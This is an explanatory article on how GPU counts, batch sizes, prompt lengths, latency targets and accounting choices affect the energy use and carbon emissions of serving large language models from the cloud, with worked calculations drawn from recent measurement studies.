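# The carbon footprint of serving language models from the cloud: GPU counts, batch sizes, prompt lengths and reporting

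## What happens when a cloud model answers a prompt, and where do the emissions arise?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Most people use one through the cloud. They type a prompt into an app or web page, the prompt travels to a data centre, and a company such as Google or OpenAI runs the model there and sends back the answer. Generating the electricity the machines use usually releases greenhouse gases, which are the service's *operational emissions*. Making the chips, servers and buildings also released gases, known as *embodied emissions*. Accountants spread these over the working life of the equipment and assign a small share to each answer.

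The emissions from one answer depend on the model and the power grid. They also depend on how the company runs the service: how many chips hold each copy of the model, how many users share that copy, how long their prompts may be, and how much capacity the company keeps ready for busy hours.

### From the queue to the last token

Models read and write text in units called *tokens*. The chip company NVIDIA estimates that one token is about three quarters of an English word. Models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations at once, and a large model does not fit on one GPU. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. At one byte each, they take up 405 GB, while an H100, a common NVIDIA data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory. Providers therefore use *tensor parallelism*, which splits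 each layer of the model across several GPUs that work on the same token together. A busy service runs many copies of the model, and each copy, together with the GPUs that hold it, is called a *replica*.

A new request joins the queue at one replica and waits for space. The replica works on several requests at once, and the number of these is the *batch size*. When space opens up, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, a stage called *prefill*. It then writes the answer one token at a time, which is called *decode*. Throughout both stages, the GPUs hold intermediate results, known as keys and values, for every token so far. This store, the *KV cache*, saves the model from recomputing the entire text before each new token.

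*Asymptotic Optimality of $c\mu$-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint* (Li, Wang and Si, 2026) traces a toy request with a four-token prompt and a three-token answer. The software splits the prompt into chunks of two tokens. In the first step, the GPU processes the first chunk and stores its keys and values in a cache, but produces no output. In the second step, it processes the second chunk and produces the first token of the answer. Each later step takes the newest token as input, adds its keys and values to the cache and produces another token. Two such steps finish the answer, and the cache space becomes free. An answer of *n* tokens needs *n* − 1 decode steps because prefill produces the first token.

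The same researchers timed these steps on an NVIDIA H800, which is closely related to the H100, and found that a simple sum fits the results very well. Each step takes 7.8 milliseconds of fixed overhead, plus about 0.023 milliseconds for every prompt token in prefill, plus 0.00004 milliseconds for every cached token the GPU reads or writes. For a 500-token prompt and a 300-token answer, with nobody else on the GPU, this sum gives about 19 milliseconds for prefill and 2.3 seconds for the 299 decode steps. The fit is typically off by about 2.3 milliseconds, so the times for such short steps are rough. Still, generating the answer takes something like a hundred times as long as processing the prompt, although the answer has fewer tokens.

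Decode is slow because the GPU has to read all the model weights from memory at every step (Gaikwad, 2026, *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*) and gets only one token per request in return. Engineers therefore call decode memory-bound, while they call prefill compute-bound. But a single read of the weights can serve every request in the batch. By Li and colleagues' formula, adding 99 more requests, each with a thousand tokens in the cache, lengthens the step from 7.8 to about 12 milliseconds, and the step then yields a hundred tokens instead of one.

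In *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used by prefill and decode separately. They found that decode used most of the energy except in tasks with the shortest outputs, such as sorting texts into categories. They tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

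What stops a provider from enlarging the batch for ever is partly the memory that the KV cache occupies. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) gives the approximate size for one request, in bytes, as

> 2 × layers × tokens so far × KV heads × dimension per head × bytes per number

The product includes a factor of 2 because each token has both a key and a value, and the KV heads are the parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. The model and its number format fix everything in the product except the token count, so a request with 20,000 tokens takes forty times the memory of one with 500. An eight-GPU H100 server has 640 GB of GPU memory, according to NVIDIA. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 GB of it, which leaves at most 235 GB for all users' caches.

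Current serving software can re-form the batch after every step, so a waiting request can immediately take the place of a finished one. This method is called continuous batching. Some systems keep the cache of a finished request in GPU or ordinary memory, as *Simple is Better* (2026) describes. If a later prompt opens with the same text, such as the earlier turns of a conversation, the model can reuse that part of the cache and prefill only the new text, a technique that *Vesta* (2026) sets out.

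### Two kinds of waiting

A user notices two delays. *Time to first token* is the wait between sending a prompt and seeing the answer begin, including queueing, prefill and network time. *Inter-token latency* is the time between consecutive tokens of the answer. NVIDIA's *Metrics* calculates its average by subtracting time to first token from total response time, then dividing by the number of output tokens minus one.

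A *latency target*, or service-level objective, is the response time that a provider commits to meeting. The industry consortium MLCommons sets such limits in its benchmark rules. For the open model GPT-OSS 120B, MLCommons (2026) requires that 99% of requests in the "interactive" test get their first token within 2 seconds and take no more than 15 milliseconds per token after that. The "server" test allows 3 seconds and 80 milliseconds. At three quarters of a word per token, the per-token limits work out to roughly 50 and 9 words a second, both faster than most people read.

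Responding faster to each user reduces the machine's total output. NVIDIA ran Llama 3.1 70B on four H100s with prompts of 467 tokens and answers of 256. At two requests a second, the first token arrived after 62 milliseconds on average and the GPUs generated 498 tokens a second. When requests arrived without pause, the same four GPUs generated 4,103 tokens a second, but the average wait for a first token grew to 9.1 seconds. A provider with a latency target has to choose a load between these two extremes. It also has to meet the target during peak hours and breakdowns, so it keeps more machines ready than average demand needs, a practice called *overprovisioning*.

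### From watts to grams

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's measurements of the electricity used by the machines behind its Gemini assistant. For the median text prompt in May 2025, active AI chips accounted for 58% of the energy, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them for 25%. Idle machines used 10%, and cooling, power conversion and other building overhead used the remaining 8% or so.

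Engineers express that last part as *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. Google's fleet averages 1.09. To get from energy to emissions one more number is necessary, the *carbon intensity* of the electricity, meaning the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour, in grams of CO2 equivalent. The footprint of one query then follows from two lines:

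> energy per query = node power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second × PUE
>
> emissions per query = energy per query × carbon intensity + a share of embodied emissions

A node is one server, including its GPUs, processors, memory and fans. "Tokens per second" measures the whole node's output for all users. Dividing an answer's length in tokens by this speed gives the answer's share of node time, and multiplying that time by the node's power gives the energy attributed to the answer.

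The Microsoft study *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) uses the energy formula and lists its inputs, so it can serve as a worked example. Each node has eight H100 GPUs and a maximum draw of 10.2 kW. A busy node draws around 70% of that, or 7.14 kW. It generates about 3,660 tokens a second when running Llama 3.1 405B with 500-token prompts and 2,000-token answers.

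- 7,140 watts ÷ 3,660 tokens per second = 1.95 joules per token.
- 300 tokens × 1.95 joules = 585 joules, or 0.16 watt-hours (Wh).
- 0.16 Wh × an assumed PUE of 1.2 = 0.195 Wh.
- 0.195 Wh × an assumed carbon intensity of 380 g/kWh = 0.07 g of CO2 equivalent.

The answer accounts for 0.08 seconds of node time. Its reader waits far longer than that, but shares the node with many others.

This illustration uses a model from 2024 and a GPU that is now several generations old. In more recent NVIDIA tests with the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, an H100 generated 2,209 tokens a second and a newer B200 generated 6,920, partly because it used a more compact number format. In the company's latest benchmark results, a 72-chip Vera Rubin machine generated 1.18 million tokens a second with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, under latency limits of 2 seconds and 80 milliseconds.

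Even for the old hardware, the inputs allow a wide range of results. Oviedo and colleagues let node power range mostly between 40% and 90% of the maximum, and PUE between 1.05 and 1.40. The 300-token answer takes 0.10 Wh with both at the low end and 0.29 Wh with both at the high end. The speed is even less certain, because the 3,660 tokens a second come from NVIDIA's benchmarks, which NVIDIA runs at maximum load and without a latency target. A second source in the same Microsoft dataset gives only 2,050 tokens a second for the same model, GPU type and text lengths. Changing only the speed to that figure raises the result from 0.195 to 0.35 Wh.

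The example is also mismatched, because it applies a speed for 2,000-token answers to a 300-token answer. NVIDIA's throughput figures count only output tokens, so time spent on prefill lowers the reported speed. The effect is larger for short answers, which have fewer tokens to spread that time over. With prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128, the node produces 449 tokens a second, which works out at 16 joules per token. The study's simulation uses both sets of speeds and varies speed with answer length. Its median for this model is 0.39 Wh, twice the figure in the example.

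Joules per token can mislead for a related reason: emissions depend on total energy, which can rise while the energy per token falls. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) split the energy of a batch into a fixed part, for prefill and setup, and an amount that each decode step adds. They ran a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on an H200 GPU with 16 requests at a time and prompts of about 4,000 tokens. Lengthening the answers from 10 tokens to 512 cut the energy per token from 7.46 joules to 0.72, but raised the energy of the whole batch fivefold, from 1.19 kilojoules to 5.93.

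The 0.07 g in the worked example covers only operational emissions, and the figure depends on the accounting method. *Location-based accounting* uses the mix of the local grid, while *market-based accounting* credits the company for clean power it has bought. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google's electricity emissions in 2024 were 345 g/kWh by the location-based method and 94 g/kWh by the market-based one. The same answer would therefore count as 0.067 g by the first method and 0.018 g by the second.

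The embodied share is harder to determine because it requires estimating the emissions from making the hardware and then deciding how to divide them. Google divides them by the number of prompts. In its market-based figures for the median prompt, the hardware and the company's direct emissions account for 0.010 g of the 0.033 g total, and electricity accounts for the rest.

### Which choice moves which term

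Shi, Shen and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Energy*, draw a useful line through the formula. The workload and the computing set-up determine how much energy the computers use. Where and when the provider runs them determines how much carbon each unit of that energy causes. The operational choices fall on either side of that line, except that some of them also alter the embodied share:

| Choice | Term of the formula |
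|---|---|
| GPUs per replica | Node power and tokens per second, rarely by the same factor; also the embodied share |
| Batch size | Tokens per second, and to a lesser degree node power |
| Prompt length | Tokens per second, through extra prefill work and the cache space that each request occupies |
| Answer length | Output tokens, and with them tokens per second |
| Spare capacity | The embodied share, plus the energy of idle nodes, which the formula for a busy node leaves out |
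| Location and time of day | Carbon intensity and PUE |
| Years in service | The embodied share |

A latency target limits the batch size, and therefore the tokens per second, and means the provider must keep nodes in reserve. It enters the emissions calculation through these effects rather than as a separate term.

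## How does batch size change the energy of each answer?

Each time a GPU reads the model's weights, it uses them for every request in the batch, so the energy per answer falls steeply as more users share the GPU. Each additional request saves less, and the batch can grow only until the GPU runs out of memory or each user's text arrives too slowly.

### Why thirty requests cost little more than one

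A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each has 70 GB of weights, which fit on a single H100 with 80 GB of memory. To write one token for one user, the GPU has to read all 70 GB. NVIDIA rates its memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, so this takes 70 ÷ 3,350 seconds, or about 21 milliseconds. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 140 billion operations. The GPU can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it could finish the arithmetic in 0.07 milliseconds and spends nearly the whole step waiting for data.

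A second user's token shares that reading, and its extra 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic fits easily into the waiting time. The second user also adds a separate KV cache to the reading. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 KV heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, the cache formula gives 0.33 MB per token, or 0.33 GB for a request of 1,000 tokens.

Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, put the shared and the private reading into one formula:

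> bytes read per output token = weight bytes ÷ batch size + KV bytes per token × tokens so far

The formula's estimates of memory traffic differed by less than 0.2% on average from measurements on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Batching shrinks the formula's first term and leaves the second unchanged.

The energy follows the same pattern, with one addition. A GPU draws *static power* whether or not it is doing useful work, so waiting costs energy too. An idle H100 drew about 69 watts in tests by Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, and about 120 watts in those of Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026), in *Understanding Efficiency*. Reading memory costs more still. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, cite figures for a closely related GPU of about 93 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per byte read and 0.5 picojoules per 16-bit operation.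 With those figures and 100 watts of static power, a rough estimate for the 70-billion-parameter example looks like this:

| One decode step | 1 request | 30 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Data read | 70.3 GB | 79.8 GB |
| Time | 21.0 ms | 23.8 ms |
| Energy to read memory | 6.5 J | 7.4 J |
| Static energy | 2.1 J | 2.4 J |
| Energy for arithmetic | 0.07 J | 2.1 J |
| Tokens produced | 1 | 30 |
| Energy per token | 8.7 J | 0.4 J |

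The step takes 14% longer and produces 30 times as many tokens, so the energy per token falls about 22-fold. Each user's output slows only from 48 to 42 tokens a second.

Real steps take longer than this estimate. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that an H100 serving one request on a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters does not read its memory at full speed, because the CPU takes time to launch each small program on the GPU. The estimate is still about right. Verma measured 12.85 joules per token for a single request on Qwen3-32B, whose 16-bit weights are about 65 GB.

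Ma and colleagues measured how much a larger batch slows each user. They ran 11 recent open models on H100 and H200 GPUs with batches of up to 64. Going from 1 request to 32 lengthened the time between tokens by only 9% to 34% on *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token, but by a factor of 2.5 to 4 on *mixture-of-experts* models. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so one request needs only a small part of the weights. Another request may use other experts, and the GPU then has to read those as well.

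Raising the batch size from 1 to 64 cut energy per token roughly 24- to 41-fold on the dense models and 8- to 13-fold on the mixture-of-experts models. The mixture-of-experts models saved proportionally less partly because they already used less energy at batch 1. For a single request, Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, used 1.95 joules per token, while the dense Gemma 4 31B used 12.65.

### When arithmetic becomes the limit

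*Arithmetic intensity* is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it reads from memory. In the example, one request performs two operations per byte of weights, and a batch of thirty performs sixty. The H100 can perform about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so computing and reading take equal time at a batch size of about 295. Memory speed determines how long a step takes until the batch reaches that size. After that, arithmetic speed is the limit, so step time grows in proportion to batch size and adding requests saves little more energy per answer.

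The balance point depends on the hardware. Ma and colleagues used the speeds they actually reached with 16-bit numbers to put it at about 316 operations per byte for their H100 and 163 for their H200, which has faster memory but about the same computing speed. At 16 bits, each request contributes one operation per byte, so these figures are also the approximate batch sizes at which each GPU reaches its balance point.

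The GPU in the example can fit only about 30 requests of 1,000 tokens, far short of a batch of 295, because the weights leave 10 GB for KV caches and each cache takes 0.33 GB. Even with more memory, arithmetic would not become the limit for requests this long, because each one adds about 0.10 milliseconds for reading its own cache and only 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic.

*Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) measured the same effect. Attention, the part of the model that reads the cache, gained almost nothing from batching. At the largest batches it used all the memory bandwidth, and total output stopped rising while much of the GPU's arithmetic capacity was unused. A survey of chips, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), also describes attention during decode as limited by memory speed at any batch size.

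Even 30 requests is optimistic, because serving software does not use all of a GPU's memory for weights and caches. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, uses 90% by default, which would leave about 2 GB for caches in the example, enough for six requests. Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas (2025) ran into this limit in *From Prompts to Power* when they loaded Llama 3 70B at 16 bits onto two A100 GPUs, an older type with 80 GB each. Only about 18,000 tokens of cache fitted, too few for all their requests at once. Providers can add GPUs to a replica for more memory, but the added GPUs also use energy.

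### What measurements of whole services found

In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the broadest set of measurements. They tested 46 text, image and video generation models on seven tasks, using H100 and newer B200 GPUs, and varied the batch size and number of GPUs to produce 1,858 configurations. For language models, they sent vLLM enough requests to fill the batch to its set maximum, measured GPU energy only while it stayed full, and divided that energy by the number of tokens generated in the same period. This excludes the partly filled batches at the start and end of a test, so the results approximate a busy service. They also leave out the energy used by CPUs, cooling and idle machines, which a full footprint has to include.

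Larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of three to five because total output rose faster than power draw, even though the time between tokens also rose. For Qwen 3 Coder 30B on one B200, the saving levelled off at a batch size of around 512 requests. DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model on eight B200s, was still becoming more efficient at the largest batch that fitted in memory, so more memory would have lowered its energy per token further.

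Verma reports a far larger effect. He ran five model versions on one H100 with a hundred school mathematics problems and measured the GPU's energy per output token:

| Model | Batch 1 | Batch 16 | Batch 64 | Fall from 1 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.03 J | 0.29 J | 0.091 J | 44× |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.70 J | 0.32 J | 0.10 J | 47× |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.85 J | 0.88 J | 0.30 J | 43× |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 8.16 J | 0.60 J | 0.227 J | 36× |
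| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 6.67 J | 0.66 J | 0.21 J | 32× |

The three dense 16-bit models account for Verma's headline range of 43 to 47 times.

The two results are compatible because they start from different batch sizes. Verma starts from a single request, the most wasteful way to run a GPU. Chung and colleagues set out to represent busy services, and the smallest batches in their comparison of number formats are 8 to 16. From batch 16 to batch 64, Verma's figures fall only about threefold. The formula for bytes read explains why. Going from 1 request to 16 removes 94% of the weight reading per token, while going from 16 to 64 removes less than 5% of the original amount, and later increases save even less. On a B200, Chung and colleagues measured 0.209 joules per token for Qwen 3 32B in ordinary conversation at batch 128 and 0.151 at batch 512, a saving of 28% for four times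 as many requests.

Providers waste the most energy per token when a replica is nearly empty. A service that already runs 64 requests at a time can still make a moderate saving with larger batches, while one that handles two or three at a time during quiet hours may use ten times as much energy per token. Benchmarks that fix the batch size at 1 therefore give figures far above those of a busy service.

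Total power rises much more slowly than output when more prompts are batched together, a point also made in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Caravaca and colleagues measured both for Llama 3.1 405B on sixteen A100s. One 300-token prompt with a 300-token answer took 15.4 seconds and used 21.7 Wh of GPU energy. A hundred such prompts, submitted together, took 29.4 seconds and used 60.4 Wh, or 0.6 Wh each. Average power rose by 46%, while output per second rose 52-fold.

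### Smaller numbers save energy only in larger batches

Chung and colleagues found that storing a model's weights in fewer bits saved energy most consistently at large batch sizes. This is the reverse of what we would expect if reading the weights takes so much energy when the batch is small. They compared models in FP8, an 8-bit number format, with the same models in a 16-bit format at the same batch size. At batches of 8 to 16, FP8 used more energy in all seven comparisons, by 13% to 56%. At batches of 17 to 64, it used less in 6 of 13. Above 64, it used less in 11 of 12, with a median saving of 11%.

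They give two reasons. FP8 adds work because the GPU has to convert and rescale numbers around each large multiplication. The GPU's 8-bit arithmetic is also faster, so a small batch leaves even more of its capacity unused while the GPU still draws static power. FP8 needed a smaller batch to save time than to save energy. It was faster in 11 of 13 comparisons at batch sizes between 17 and 64.

In other tests, the crossover depended on the software and the format. Delavande and colleagues used an 8-bit method that unpacks the weights as it runs, and decode often took two to three times as much energy as with 32-bit numbers. The GPU was often idle between many small operations, so moving fewer bytes did not help. But in Verma's table, Qwen3-32B compressed with a different method, AWQ, needed 36% less energy than the 16-bit version at batch 1 and 24% less at batch 64. A provider therefore has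 to measure its own combination of model, format and serving program.

Comparing formats at equal batch size also leaves out a benefit of smaller formats. At 16 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model would take up 140 GB, too much for one H100. At 8 bits it fits and leaves some room for caches. Where memory limits the batch, a smaller format can save energy by making room for more requests, even if it saves nothing at a fixed batch size.

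### Keeping the batch full

The batch size in all these formulas is the number of requests that receive a token at each step. It can be smaller than the maximum set in the software, because there may be too few requests to reach that maximum and because answers differ greatly in length, so some finish before others.

The older method, *static batching*, starts a group of requests together and admits no others until the last one has finished. Suppose four answers run to 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens. The GPU takes 1,000 steps to produce 1,600 tokens, an average of 1.6 per step, although the batch size is nominally 4. For the last 700 steps, it reads all the weights for one user. Over the whole run, it reads two and a half times as much weight data per token as it would if the batch stayed full.

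Continuous batching avoids this, because a waiting request takes over as soon as the 100-token answer ends. The new request's prompt goes through prefill while the other requests continue to decode. The GPU combines the large multiplications by the weights across all active requests but computes attention separately for each, because each has its own cache. Niu and colleagues tested their energy formula on batches whose requests finished at different times. It remained accurate when they used the average number of tokens actually produced per step.

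Verma compared static and continuous batching by running Qwen3-8B on one H100, with all requests available from the start. Static batches of 128 produced 10,230 tokens a second, and continuous batching produced 17,686. Better scheduling may not explain the whole difference, because the software chose how many requests to run together in the continuous test.

Delavande and colleagues measured energy instead. Llama 3.1 8B used 0.12 Wh per request when they handled requests one after another, and 0.0096 Wh, 12.5 times less, on a server with continuous batching and other improvements. They also report a hundredfold reduction from 0.12 Wh, to 0.0011 Wh, when requests arrived exactly half a second apart. That figure is hard to accept because a GPU that idles at 120 watts, as theirs did, uses 0.017 Wh in half a second, fifteen times the energy they attribute to each request. The measurement probably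 left out the time between requests.

Continuous batching cannot fill a batch when too few people are sending requests. With continuous batching, a long prompt that joins the batch also lengthens that step for everyone in it. A 500-token piece of a prompt would delay every other user's next token by about 12 milliseconds, based on Li and colleagues' prefill timing of 0.023 milliseconds per prompt token.

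### How a latency target caps the batch

Pyltsov and Zeng (2026), in *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute*, treat a batch size as permissible if the requests' caches fit in memory and 95% of the gaps between tokens stay within the latency target. For Llama 3.1 70B on H100s, they assume targets of 30 milliseconds for conversation and 50 milliseconds for agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps). Offline work has no target because nobody is waiting for it.

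The number of requests that fit in GPU memory can be estimated by dividing the free memory by the cache of an average request. This cache includes the whole prompt but only half the answer, because requests in a running batch are on average halfway through their answers. A model's design affects this limit as much as its size does. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two Microsoft models on the same GPU. Phi-3 Small has nearly twice as many parameters as Phi-3 Mini, but Mini's cache takes three times as much memory. At large batch sizes, Small used less energy per answer because more of its requests fit in memory.

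Whether memory or latency limits the batch size depends on how tight the latency target is. In the 70-billion-parameter example, memory limits the batch to 30 requests, and each request gets a token every 23.8 milliseconds, so a looser target changes nothing. A target of 22 milliseconds, which is 8% faster, limits the batch to 11 requests, and the GPU then reads two and a half times as many bytes for each token. No batch size can meet a target below 21 milliseconds, because reading the weights takes that long even for one request.

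Ma and colleagues found the same limit in practice. The largest dense model they tested could not meet a target of 25 milliseconds per token at any batch size, and 4 of their 11 models could not meet a target of 10 milliseconds. A provider that wants such speeds has to change something else, such as the number of GPUs the weights are split across.

Latency is more likely to limit batch size with mixture-of-experts models, because each additional request noticeably slows responses for every user. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-Coder 30B produced a token every 5.3 milliseconds for a single user, every 21.4 milliseconds at a batch size of 32 and every 25.6 milliseconds at 64. A 25-millisecond target would rule out a batch of 64, even though the GPU had enough memory for it.

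Operators also need a margin, since targets usually apply to the slowest few per cent of responses and the average step is a poor guide to those. Among the batch sizes that meet the latency target, *SLIM* (2026) selects the one with the highest total output, but it rejects any size at which output has fallen too far behind the number of requests. This avoids batch sizes that make users wait longer while the machine produces hardly any more.

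How much speed users need depends on what they do with the text. Chung and colleagues argued in their 2025 benchmark that someone reading a chat answer gains nothing once words appear faster than they can read. Even at batch 30, each user in the example receives about 31 words a second, several times reading speed. A programmer who needs the complete code before running it benefits from a faster answer. According to Caravaca and colleagues, real services often prioritize latency and run smaller batches than their hardware could handle. Providers can fill the batch completely with offline jobs, which is one reason they can sell those jobs at a discount.

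## How many GPUs should run one copy of a model?

A copy of a model usually uses the least energy per answer when it runs on just enough GPUs to hold its weights and the caches for a well-filled batch of requests. With fewer GPUs, there is too little memory for the caches, so each reading of the weights serves only a handful of requests. More GPUs deliver each user's text sooner but use more energy per token. Providers may still add them because they can be the only way to meet a tight latency target.

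### How several GPUs share one model

With tensor parallelism on two GPUs, each holds half of every weight matrix and the caches for half of the attention heads. Both receive the same token, multiply it by their half of the weights and get a partial result. They have to add these results before the calculation can continue, in an exchange called an all-reduce. Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* that a dense model needs about two all-reduces per layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so its GPUs stop to exchange results about 160 times in every decode step.

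For Llama 3.1 8B, each message carries only 8 KiB per request, or 512 KiB for a batch of 64. At small batch sizes, most of the overhead comes from the delay in each exchange rather than the amount of data. *TokenJoule* (2026), an energy model that its developers checked against runs on up to eight A100s, also attributes the wasted energy to delays. Splitting a layer makes each GPU's already tiny tasks even smaller, and the GPUs draw static power while they wait for the CPU to launch the next task or for each other to catch up.

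*Pipeline parallelism*, which gives the first layers to one GPU and the later layers to another, needs less communication than tensor parallelism. But a token still has to pass through every layer in turn, so a single answer comes hardly any faster, and GPUs sit idle when their layers have no work. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) compared three ways of dividing work among 16 GPUs, and pure tensor parallelism used the least energy in every workload.

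Mixture-of-experts models can also use *expert parallelism*, which places whole experts on different GPUs instead of splitting each one. Each mixture-of-experts layer then typically needs two exchanges between GPUs, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). The first sends each token to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and the second brings the results back. The attention layers have no experts, so they still need another method, such as tensor parallelism.

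### At the same batch size, more GPUs use more energy

In theory, splitting a model across GPUs uses no extra energy. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model with 30 requests, one H100 needs 23.8 milliseconds to read the weights and caches. Two H100s read half each and finish in 11.9 milliseconds, so together they use as much energy as one.

The exchanges between GPUs also take time. If each took 20 microseconds (an assumed figure), 160 of them would add 3.2 milliseconds to the step. Users would still get their tokens much sooner than from one GPU, but total GPU time per token would rise by 27%.

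Chung and colleagues ran the same models on different numbers of GPUs and compared the results at equal batch sizes. On B200s, adding GPUs raised the energy per token in every comparison but shortened the time between tokens in only 81% of them. In the other 19%, the provider would have used more energy for no gain in speed. On H100s, adding GPUs always reduced latency and raised energy in 93% of comparisons.

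Fernandez and colleagues measured the trade for Llama 3.1 8B, handling one request at a time on older GPUs:

| GPUs | Change in latency | Change in energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −40% | +29% |
| 4 | −61% | +55% |

Four GPUs take 39% as long as one, so they use 1.55 times as much GPU time, which matches the extra energy. This test is the worst case for splitting, because a model this small doesn't need the extra memory to handle a single request.

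Chung and colleagues found a smaller penalty in their 2025 benchmark. When they ran the same model on A100s, energy per answer barely changed between one GPU and two, then rose significantly with more. They expect a larger penalty where the links between GPUs are slow. That may explain part of the gap between the two studies, since Fernandez and colleagues used PCIe A100s, which generally have slower links than the A100s in large cloud servers.

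### When memory limits the batch, a second GPU saves energy

A replica needs only one set of weights, however many GPUs it has. Nearly all the memory on an added GPU is therefore free for caches:

> requests per GPU = (memory per GPU − weights ÷ number of GPUs) ÷ cache per request

In the 70-billion-parameter example, one H100 has 10 GB left after loading the weights, enough for 30 requests of 1,000 tokens. Two H100s have 90 GB left, enough for about 275. A GPU with full memory reads about 80 GB per step however many GPUs share the model, so a step still takes about 24 milliseconds. Doubling the number of GPUs therefore allows about nine times as many users to be served at the same speed.

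The table extends the example to eight GPUs, with the same energy figures as before and no allowance for communication.

| GPUs | Memory left for caches | Requests that fit | Requests per GPU | GPU time per token | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 GB | 30 | 30 | 0.79 ms | 0.40 J |
| 2 | 90 GB | 275 | 137 | 0.17 ms | 0.14 J |
| 4 | 250 GB | 763 | 191 | 0.13 ms | 0.12 J |
| 8 | 570 GB | 1,740 | 217 | 0.11 ms | 0.12 J |

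Adding a second GPU cuts GPU time per token about 4.6-fold. The cut would still be fourfold with the assumed 3.2 milliseconds of communication added to each step. Energy per token falls less, by a factor of 2.8, because every token needs about 0.07 joules for arithmetic and 0.03 joules to read its own cache, regardless of batch size. Going from two GPUs to four saves little, and from four to eight almost nothing, so real communication overhead could easily exceed those savings.

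Adding a second GPU reduces GPU time per token far more if the serving software uses only 90% of the memory, as vLLM does by default. One H100 then has room for six requests and two have room for about 225, so using two cuts GPU time per token about 19-fold.

Chung and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-OSS 120B. Its weights, stored at about four bits per parameter, fill some 60 GB of an H100's 80 GB, so one H100 could run at most 64 requests together. Adding a second H100 raised that limit to 2,048 and cut the lowest achievable energy per token by 68%. A single B200, with 180 GB of memory, could already run 3,072 requests together, so a second one added communication overhead without saving energy.

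Their results for a larger model, Qwen 3 235B in an 8-bit format, show both effects. At equal batch sizes, two B200s used less energy per token than four. But two B200s have about 125 GB left after loading the weights, while four have 485 GB, so four could run much larger batches. They reached the lowest energy per token of any set-up tested, about 0.4 joules.

Shi and colleagues let the batch size vary in their tests. For each set-up, they raised the request rate to the highest throughput that still met the latency targets, then measured the energy per request and added an estimate for the host computer. Using more GPUs often raised the energy per request for the smaller Gemma models, but lowered it on both A100s and H100s for the 31-billion-parameter model. At 16 bits, that model's weights would take 62 GB, too much for one of the 40 GB A100s they used and enough to leave little room on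 an 80 GB H100.

These savings depend on having enough users to fill the larger batch. If only 30 people are using the service, a replica with room for 275 requests still runs a batch of 30, and the second GPU adds only speed and communication between the GPUs.

A provider with two GPUs and a model that fits on one can also run two separate replicas. Bhimani and colleagues compared the options on a pair of desktop machines with 128 GB of memory each. For a single user, splitting one copy across both machines cut the time between tokens to 52–73% of what it was on one machine. The pair's peak output was typically 1.59 times that of one machine. The split copy produced more text in total than two replicas would have when there were few simultaneous requests, but the replicas generally produced more when there were many. At any given number of requests, a single machine used the least GPU energy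 per token.

Memory was rarely scarce in those tests, and the machines exchanged data over two direct 200-gigabit Ethernet connections instead of the faster links inside a data-centre server, so the results are weak evidence about a data-centre model that barely fits on one GPU. Changing the weights from 16 bits to 4 sped up decoding for a single user more than adding a second machine did, and this finding probably does carry over. A provider that needs more speed can therefore try a smaller number format before adding hardware, if the model's answers stay good enough.

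### Spreading experts across a whole rack

Large mixture-of-experts models need big batches even more than dense models do, because each expert handles only some of the tokens. If a layer has 64 experts and sends each token to four of them, a batch of 64 requests gives each expert an average of four tokens per step. A batch of 2,048 requests gives each expert an average of 128, and its weights are read once for all of them. Expert parallelism makes such batches possible by pooling the memory of many GPUs and sending all the tokens for an expert to one place. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists this grouping of tokens as one of the method's main benefits, although the paper is about training rather than serving.

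Whether the method saves energy depends heavily on the links between GPUs. In *PALS*, Hankendi, Yu and colleagues (2026) spread experts across one, two and three servers. With three servers, tokens produced per joule fell by 30% for Qwen-MoE and by 15% for Mixtral. Qwen-MoE's traffic between servers used up the network's capacity. Mixtral does more arithmetic per expert, so communication takes up a smaller share of its time.

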